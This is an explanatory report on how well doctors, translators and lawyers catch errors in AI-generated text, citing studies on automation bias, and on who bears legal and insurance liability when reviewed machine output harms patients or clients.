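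The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2026. It held that an unauthorised person can carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor if the solicitor stays responsible for the tasks and supervises them properly. This makes Garfield's plan easier to defend, since a solicitor can supervise routine work without approving each letter. But both rulings were about human employees. A solicitor can rely on a trainee to ask when unsure, and a court might expect closer checks on software that doesn't ask.

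### Why the same batch can be enough for one and not the other

Garfield and Doctronic each do one narrow job, exclude the work where a mistake would be most dangerous, and have a named professional responsible for the output. They differ mainly in how much damage an error can do before somebody corrects it.

A debtor who receives a demand for the wrong amount has good reason to object, and the firm can withdraw the letter or correct the claim. Even a court judgment against someone who never replied can sometimes be reversed. Some errors are permanent, such as missing the legal deadline for suing, but the claim limit keeps most losses below £10,000. A patient can stop taking a drug that should not have been renewed, and he receives at most 90 days' supply, but he may not know that anything is wrong until he starts bleeding. A pharmacist might notice a dangerous combination of drugs but would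 not know about an ulcer that nobody has mentioned.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful error in a Garfield letter costs 500 pounds on average and that a solicitor's 12.50-pound check catches 70% of such errors. Checking every letter is worthwhile only if more than about 3.6% contain a harmful error. A clean batch of 250 letters puts the rate below about 1.2%, so Young could reasonably move to sampling.

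If reviewing a renewal costs and saves as much as reviewing an AI-written patient message did in the earlier example, it is worthwhile when more than one renewal in 1,000 contains a harmful error. Finding no harmful errors in 250 renewals can't rule out a rate that high. The state would need about 3,000 renewals without one. If the benefit of review exceeds its cost, the extra 2,750 reviews are also worthwhile, because they protect patients while the state gathers evidence.

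Utah could also set a different number of cases for each group of drugs. The current rule uses 250 for both allergy tablets and blood thinners. An error in renewing an allergy tablet is rarely serious, so 250 cases may be plenty, but even 3,000 may be too few for blood thinners.

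## How well people catch machine errors

When doctors review 250 prescription renewals and find no harmful errors, the result is reassuring only if they would have noticed one. The federal rule on hospital translations and the doctor's signature on an AI scribe's note also rely on reviewers noticing errors. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving reviewers machine output with known errors and counting how many they catch. Qualified reviewers missed a large share of the errors, including some that could have killed a patient.

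People miss machine errors partly because of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a test of AI-drafted patient messages in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained significant errors: one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

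In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI-written drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits.

For each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, so a clinic could not have relied on edits as proof of careful review. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

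The earlier calculation for AI-written messages was based on a reviewer catching half of the harmful errors. If the reviewer catches only a third, a 5-dollar review is worth its cost when more than about one message in 670 contains a harmful error, instead of one in 1,000. Review can therefore be worth paying for even when it misses most of the errors, but the clinic shouldn't treat a reviewed message as safe.

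This was a small simulation, and doctors may be more careful with patients they know. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at work in a large New York health system. They used only 19.4% of the drafts they received, which suggests they don't accept whatever the software writes, but it doesn't show whether they caught the errors in the drafts they used.

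Careful editing can also cancel the time AI drafts save, which gives doctors who adopted the tool to save time a reason to skim. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)).

### Translations the doctor can't read

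Doctors who don't know a translation's language can't check it by reading it, as they can an English draft. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They did this first without help, then again with one of two aids.

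Thirty physicians received an automatic quality score from a program that compared the English with the Chinese. The score had three levels, from "consistent" with the source to missing significant parts of its meaning. The other 35 received a back-translation, in which Google Translate translated its own Chinese back into English.

The quality score improved the physicians' decisions overall. On a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, their average rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But the physicians with back-translations were much better at spotting dangerous sentences:

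| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the Chinese version | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and the drugs to take for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| An operation to drain the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The quality score did better overall because it helped physicians recognise good translations. Back-translation can make a good translation look bad by adding mistakes of its own, or hide an error by accidentally correcting it. The quality score can also miss dangerous errors, because its developers trained it to judge general quality rather than danger to patients. It labelled two of the nine sentences with moderate or worse risk as consistent with the English.

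Physicians given the quality score rated their confidence in it at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those given back-translations. If a hospital let its doctors choose, it might well end up with the quality score, which is worse at catching dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but didn't test this.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which needed a bilingual review. Each person first decided alone, then with one of these aids:

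- coloured highlights on suspected errors;
- a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality;
- a back-translation;
- a table of questions about the English text, with one set of answers from the original and one from the back-translation.

Every aid except the highlights improved decisions, and the question table helped most. A reader who sees two different answers to "How many days should you stay home?" knows which part of the text to check. Highlighting Spanish words is much less useful to a reader who doesn't know Spanish.

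Even so, only 25 of the 73 participants made the right decision more than 70% of the time overall, when guessing would give 50%. Participants also recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. The question table could help the nurse decide which sheets to hold back, but it can't replace a translator.

### Translators who can read both languages

Professional translators miss errors too. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 of them correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations. Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw highlights on suspected errors.

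The highlights came from three sources. One set marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed. A second marked words for which the translation program's uncertainty was high, and a third came from a separate program trained to detect errors. The table shows the percentage of translators who corrected some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | No highlights | Other translators' edits | Program's uncertainty | Trained error detector |
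|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Title translated too literally | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "No" removed from a finding | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Wrong acronym (one of several) | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Without highlights, the professional translators corrected fewer than half of the critical errors. Only six translators worked in each condition, so the figures for individual errors are rough, but the overall improvement with highlights is plausible.

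The highlights based on the program's uncertainty marked all 13 errors, but the translators corrected only 60% of those errors. They had reason to distrust these highlights, since they left at least three-quarters of the marked text unchanged. Some called the highlights a distraction, and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results suggest the highlights did help, so translators seem to be no better than physicians at judging which aids help them.

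A reviewer also doesn't bring every draft up to the same standard. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators who started from poorer machine drafts tended to produce poorer final texts. However, DeepL produced the best drafts of the three programs, but the corrected versions scored slightly below those that started from Systran.

### Doctors given wrong advice

A diagnosis is harder to check than a drug name, because the doctor has to work out the right answer herself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations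 contained deliberate errors.

The physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so some didn't see the faulty advice.

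The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap could be the loss of useful help. But wrong advice can also make professionals less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals below its starting level.

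Experienced people catch more machine errors than inexperienced people do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

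No well-known comparable study has planted fabricated citations in a draft and counted how many a lawyer catches. The sanctions cases show lawyers who missed fake citations, but not how many others caught them before filing. The doctors' results may not apply to fake citations, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a database. Judging whether a real case supports the argument is closer to the doctors' task, and lawyers could be just as bad at it.

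### Why reviewers miss errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. The translators' results are consistent with the idea. Most of them corrected an awkwardly literal title without help, but few noticed swapped numbers, which don't make a sentence read any worse. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists deferred to a category presented without any prose.

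As with AI scribes' notes, omissions are even harder to notice than fluent errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, the reply about the sick child discussed stomach viruses sensibly but never mentioned diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission. The doctors could see the parent's message, but they had to recognise the signs of diabetes themselves.

Time pressure makes all of this worse if the reviewer skips the comparison with the source. But errors can get through even without time pressure, as with the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case. Among Sarti and colleagues' translators, the faster ones did not produce clearly worse corrections, though nobody made the slower ones hurry. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are also more likely to defer to an AI's answer the harder it is to confirm independently.

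### When errors become rare

Psychologists studying visual search, the task of looking for a target among other objects, have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For example, after viewing X-rays of many suitcases without a knife, people decide more quickly that the next one doesn't contain a knife either.

Reading a message is a different task, but Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect. They suggested that the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", meaning that the doctors became less alert. Their experiment couldn't confirm this because it didn't vary the share of faulty drafts.

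Errors were also common in these experiments. Four of the 18 patient messages were faulty, as were half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians in Pakistan. Nine of the 28 Chinese sentences carried at least a moderate risk. By contrast, Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 8% of Google's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones risked significant harm. If people are less likely to catch an error when errors are rare, reviewers will do worse at work than they did in the experiments.

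Suppose that a hospital replaces its translation software with a much better program, and that its reviewers become less alert as a result. The detection rates here are invented:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 documents | 5 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that review removes | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Errors that remain | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Documents reviewed per error caught | 29 | 500 |

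Patients are much safer with the new software. Even without review, it makes 0.5 errors per 100 documents, compared with the 1.5 that remained after review with the old software. But review now removes very few errors, mostly because there are fewer to find. A reviewer who still caught 70% would remove only 0.35 per 100 documents.

Whether the hospital should keep reviewing documents depends on the cost of review. If each error costs 10,000 dollars on average, the formula for when a check is worth doing gives review a value of 350 dollars per document with the old software and 20 dollars with the new. A 5-dollar check is therefore still worth doing, but a 100-dollar one no longer is. Reviewers can also introduce mistakes, and one equally harmful mistake per 500 documents would cancel the whole benefit of review with the new software.

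### Planting errors on purpose

A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing documents with planted errors into their normal work and removing those documents before they reach a patient. If the reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 26% and 55%. The hospital can then estimate how many real errors they miss. If the same reviewers found 20 real errors in 10,000 documents, a detection rate of 40% implies that there were about 50, so they missed about 30.

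Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If the hospital planted errors in another 4.5% of documents, reviewers would again see errors in 5% of documents. If that brought detection back to 70%, reviewers would remove 0.35 real errors per 100 documents instead of 0.2. None of these experiments tested whether regular planting has this effect over months of work.

The planted errors must resemble the real ones. In Sarti and colleagues' study, the translators who worked without highlights all removed the added text, but there were some wrong acronyms that none of them corrected. A hospital could therefore get almost any detection rate by choosing which errors to plant.

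### Help from a second tool

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a second opinion from other AI models. They gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each case came with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, shown with the average of numerical ratings from three language models of different families.

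Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a second tool can help, although the trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings. The trial may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand and the other models were not especially likely to share them. Models trained on similar text may make some of the same natural mistakes, and the light would then be green despite the error.

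Asking the first model to explain itself is less dependable, because its explanation of a wrong answer can also be wrong and still read well. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explanations helped radiologists and other physicians correct a model's errors. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

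### Reviewing only the flagged passages

Flags can save a lot of reading. In Mehandru and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 28 sentences were flagged because their quality score was below the best rating. These included seven of the nine sentences with moderate or worse risk, while a random half would contain four or five. If a translator read only the flagged sentences and caught 70% of the errors there, she would catch about 54% of all the errors. That is a reasonable result if she could otherwise read only half the text, but a poor one if she had time to read it all.

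Flags may also reduce attention to the unflagged text. In Sarti and colleagues' study, the trained error detector didn't flag the added text, and only half of the translators using it corrected that error, compared with all of those working without highlights. Correction rates didn't drop for other unflagged errors, so the evidence is weak. A hospital could test for this effect by planting some errors in unflagged passages.

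### Reviewers with enough time and the right language

The evidence is mixed for the obvious remedy, a reviewer who knows both languages, has the source and isn't rushed. The strongest support is that the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors from dictated medical notes, though many of those errors were obvious nonsense. Sarti and colleagues' translators had the source and knew the necessary languages, but they corrected only 44% of the planted errors when working without highlights.

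Reviewers have to use any extra time to compare the draft with the source. In one simulation cited by *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, far less time than it takes to replay a typical visit.

The order of work may matter as much as the time. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A doctor could therefore read the patient's message and list what the reply must include before she opens the AI's draft. If her list included "check for diabetes", she would be much more likely to notice that a reply about stomach viruses left it out. However, making the list would require much of the thinking that the draft was supposed to save her.

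## Who pays when the text is wrong

Some machine-written text will hurt people even after a qualified person has approved it, because reviewers miss errors. Suppose the Vietnamese discharge sheet tells the nurse's patient to take his blood thinner twice a day, although the English says once, and he comes back with internal bleeding. Somebody can be held responsible in several ways, not all of which would compensate him.

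| Route | How it could apply here | What the patient gets if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | A licensing board investigates the nurse for handing out an unreviewed sheet | Nothing |
| Negligence by the user | He sues the nurse, arguing that a careful nurse would have called an interpreter | Damages |
| The institution's responsibility | He sues the hospital for its nurse's negligence, and for its own in buying software that it never tested in Vietnamese | Damages |
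| Civil-rights enforcement | HHS finds that the hospital skipped the translator's review that Section 1557 requires | Usually nothing directly |
| Product liability | He sues the software company for selling a defective product | Damages |

HHS could act even if the Vietnamese text was perfect, because the hospital broke the rule by skipping the review. The July 2026 change to Title VI narrowed a related kind of complaint but did not affect this one. The other ways to get damages all require an injury.

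NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, considers patients' claims against institutions "far more likely" than claims against AI developers. It has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, has also received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

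### What counts as reasonable care

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful person in the same position would have done. For doctors, courts usually base it on the profession's customs. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logical. NHS Resolution expects this test to govern claims about AI too, but says that no relevant case has yet clarified how.

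Custom is little help with a new tool, because doctors haven't yet formed a custom for using it. Hand (1932) dealt with this problem in the American case *The T.J. Hooper*, where he had to decide whether a tug needed a radio. Fifteen years later, he wrote the barge opinion that compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter after a fairly mild morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Neither tug received it, because the masters' own radios weren't working.

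Most tug companies didn't supply radios. Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts ultimately decide what care requires. He found "no custom at all", since one company equipped its tugs with radios and the rest left radios to their crews. He therefore never had to overrule a uniform practice, although lawyers often cite the case as if the entire industry had gone without radios.

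A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if somebody maintained it, and gave crews warnings they could get no other way. Software that looks up every citation in a database of judgments already nearly fits that description. If a law firm didn't use it and cited a fake case in a filing, showing that other firms don't use it either would be a weak defense. For diagnosis, *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* similarly suggests that failing to use a high-performing AI could one day breach a doctor's duty of care.

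The argument is weaker for unreviewed translations. The Seattle hospital's software was far from reliable in Somali. And as long as the federal rule requires a translator's review, a hospital has a good defense for not handing out the unreviewed version. But if the evidence for Spanish keeps improving, that defense may become harder to make for a hospital that sends Spanish-speaking patients home with only an English sheet.

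The masters' broken radios also resemble the translation apps on nurses' phones. The owner neither supplied nor supervised the radios, but that didn't excuse him. A hospital is in a similar position if it knows its staff use their own apps but neither tests those apps nor provides anything better.

American courts have rarely applied Hand's reasoning to doctors. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). In that case, Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, even though their profession considered the test unnecessary at her age.

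### Why a cautious doctor uses AI only for confirmation

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered what these rules encourage doctors to do. Suppose that a program recommends a drug dose and the patient is later injured. If the standard of care is the usual dose, the doctor's position looks like this:

| The program recommends | The doctor gives | Is she likely to be liable? |
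|---|---|---|
| The usual dose | The usual dose | No |
| The usual dose | An unusual dose | Yes |
| An unusual dose | The usual dose | No, even if the program was right |
| An unusual dose | The unusual dose | Yes |

A doctor's liability depends entirely on the treatment she gave, whatever the AI program advised, so she has nothing to gain legally by following its advice when it departs from ordinary practice. According to MedTech Dive, three law professors concluded that doctors have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients would then lose the benefit of AI in the cases where its advice is better than ordinary practice.

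This caution also protects patients when the unusual advice is wrong, and in 2019 that was a reasonable trade-off. It becomes harder to justify as the software improves. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from ordinary care well before they held a doctor liable for rejecting its advice.

Courts don't appear to have taken either step. Nor does any American court appear to have decided whether a patient can recover damages for an error in a machine-written note. The rulings of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with earlier questions:

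- A judge in Washington State held that a patient has no legal right to an AI scribe's recording of his visit, because the audio is administrative, like handwritten notes (AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).
- Courts have let claims proceed against health insurers accused of leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm instead of the required medical reviewer, according to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026).
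- In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge removed the plaintiffs' lawyer over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to 10,000 dollars of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

The Washington ruling could matter most, although other courts don't have to follow it. The recording is the only thing anyone can check the note against. If a patient can't get the recording, he may not be able to prove that he mentioned an allergy the scribe left out.

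The Massachusetts order compensated the opponents, but the clients lost their lawyer. A client who wants compensation normally has to sue for malpractice and show that he would have done better without the mistake. Roberto Mata would have struggled to do that, because his claim against Avianca was filed too late, whether or not the cited cases were real.

A suit filed in July 2026, *Winters v. OpenAI*, tests the maker's liability more directly. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). The court has grouped the case with other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco (ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*), and the allegations remain unproven.

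### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the machine

With so few verdicts, the best evidence of how juries might decide comes from experiments. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and others that the AI had missed it too. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by a company that sells such software, gives the results:

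| What jurors learned | Held the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the brain bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake whether or not the AI flagged the bleed, but the share of jurors siding with the patient was about 23 percentage points higher when it did. When jurors also learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, that share fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient also fell, from half to a third, once jurors knew how often the AI's "all clear" results were wrong.

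A saved warning is therefore damaging evidence, and a hospital might not want to keep the AI's output. But without that output, the hospital can't measure the tool's error rate and tell a jury what it is. NHS Resolution advises keeping the output, the software version, and the doctor's reasons for following or overriding the advice. These records also protect patients, because someone can use them to find warnings that doctors wrongly ignored.

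This defence works best when the tool often gives false warnings. A radiologist can fairly ignore a system whose warnings are wrong half the time, but if only one warning in 50 were false, telling the jury so might hurt her case.

The jurors in this experiment read short cases, heard no expert witnesses and didn't have to persuade each other, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. The direction of the result is more credible because other studies found the same one. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports November research suggesting that these doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found that people were more lenient toward doctors who had accepted the AI's advice, even when that advice was non-standard.

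That counts against the theory that doctors have nothing to gain from following unusual advice. It is also a problem for any rule that relies on human review. If a doctor corrects an AI draft and turns out to be wrong, jurors may blame her more than if she had approved an incorrect draft. The law would then encourage reviewers to defer to the AI, which makes them miss errors.

Doctors can reduce this risk by reading a scan on their own before they see the AI's alert, then again afterward. Bernstein's team tested this in a 2026 follow-up, Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist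 misses something.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion may also help doctors catch errors. In this scenario, though, both radiologists missed the bleed and their patients suffered the same brain damage. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who followed this procedure, so a hospital could adopt it for legal protection without checking whether it catches more errors.

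### Makers' liability in Europe and California

The European Union has made it easier to sue software companies. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

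Suppose that a hospital in Dublin gives a patient the faulty instructions about the blood thinner. Several parts of the directive would help him:

- If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and he shows that one is likely.
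- The company can't reduce his compensation by arguing that the nurse should have checked the sheet, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.
- The company's terms of service can't limit what it owes him, so a cap like the one Doctronic wrote into its terms would have no effect on this claim.

The company could point to its instructions, which probably tell users to have a professional check every translation. Courts must consider instructions when they decide whether a product is defective, but they must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. Busy people often skip checks, so the company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen someone using an unchecked translation.

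A better defence might be that the mistake is in the text rather than the software. An earlier version of the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product however the company supplies it, but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a translation program turns "minutes" into "hours", the error comes from the way the software works, so the patient has a stronger case than the newspaper's reader did. But courts will have to decide whether a wrong translation is a software defect or wrong information.

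The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A tenant who loses a case because of a mistranslated court notice, or a client whose lawyer cites fake cases, would need to claim under another law.

California made a smaller change with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature's privacy committee was concerned that courts might struggle with systems whose behaviour nobody could foresee (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025)).

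California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted alone, but it doesn't create a new right to damages. A patient still has to establish negligence or some other ground for liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The maker of an AI scribe could argue, for example, that the doctor should have read the note. In Europe, that argument might let the maker recover part of the compensation from the hospital, but it wouldn't reduce what the patient receives.

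### What insurers will and won't cover

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses caused by AI because they didn't mention it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and insurers have begun to end it (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another applies only to claims such as defamation, and a third only to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

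Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI: a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. That seems broad enough to include translation software. The exclusion could then apply to text that nobody thought worth checking, such as a hospital canteen menu. If a machine-translated menu fails to mention peanuts and a visitor has an allergic reaction, the claim is for bodily injury, which a general liability policy would normally cover. With the exclusion, the hospital might have to pay it alone.

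The published descriptions of the exclusions mention no exception for text that a person has reviewed. An insurer could encourage checking by covering reviewed translations and excluding unreviewed ones. Under a blanket exclusion, checking doesn't earn the hospital any coverage, but because the hospital bears the whole loss, it still has a reason to check more carefully or to avoid the software.

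Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports more filings with state regulators, but also that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk, since businesses that use AI everywhere find a policy that excludes it less attractive. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

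Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI scribes. When a thousand doctors each make their own mistakes, an insurer can estimate the total fairly well from past claims. If those doctors all use the same scribe, one faulty update could produce a thousand similar claims in a month, and insurers have little claims history from which to set a price for that risk.

Claims about treatment usually fall under malpractice cover instead, where insurers have been more accommodating. The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025, though some competitors were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI (*AI on Trial*, Medical Economics, 2025). In England, NHS Resolution covers negligence claims even if staff used AI in ways their hospital hadn't approved.

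Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, helps members only if a clinician keeps oversight or the final decision, according to its *New policy* (2025), so a service that renewed prescriptions without review would fall outside the policy. The policy also excludes claims arising from a tool's "failure, defects, or technical limitations". A doctor who signs a note recording an examination that never happened could therefore be covered if the patient claims she was careless, but not if the patient claims the scribe was defective.

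Other companies now sell cover specifically for AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for a law firm, describe add-ons that restore cover under defined conditions, as well as separate AI policies. They expect prices to depend more on how well a firm manages its AI. A hospital that checks a sample of its translations every month would then have figures to show the insurer, and a lower premium might offset part of the cost of checking.

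### Whether the person who signs takes the blame for others

Most of these arrangements still rely mainly on the person who signs. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts article *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* explains that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, requires the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign each entry in the record, whether or not AI drafted it.

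Critics say that this protects the wrong people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

The maker of an AI scribe decides how the software works, and the hospital decides how many patients the doctor sees. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that the errors are hard to detect. Nobody gives the doctor time to replay the day's recordings, so when she signs a note, she certifies a check she couldn't have done properly.

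Blaming the doctor also leaves the cheapest remedy, better software, unused. Suppose that doctors sign ten million of one company's notes a year and miss a harmful error in one out of every 1,000, at an average cost of 10,000 dollars. If the company prevented a tenth of those 10,000 errors by improving its software, it would save patients 10 million dollars a year. Having doctors prevent the same number by reading each note for another 30 seconds, at 150 dollars an hour, would cost 12.5 million. The company should make any such improvement that costs less than 10 million, but it has little reason to if doctors and their insurers pay for the errors.

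The loss may also fall on the patient. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a doctor could defend herself by showing that no reasonable doctor replays every recording. If the jury agrees, she isn't liable, and the patient gets no compensation unless he can prove that the hospital was negligent or the product was defective.

The reply is that when people share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them takes it. In *Mata*, one lawyer signed because he trusted the other to have done the research. A doctor who knew that the software company would pay for every mistake might read even less carefully, and she is the only person in the process who was in the room with the patient. A named person who could lose her licence also has a reason to complain about bad software, and a hospital may listen to its doctors sooner than to its patients, who may never learn about the error.

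This reply is convincing for citations. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, so it's fair to hold her fully responsible. It is much less convincing for an omission in a scribe's note or for a translation into a language the nurse can't read. The threat of punishment can make people do the checks they are able to do, but it doesn't give them the time or the knowledge of Vietnamese that these checks require.

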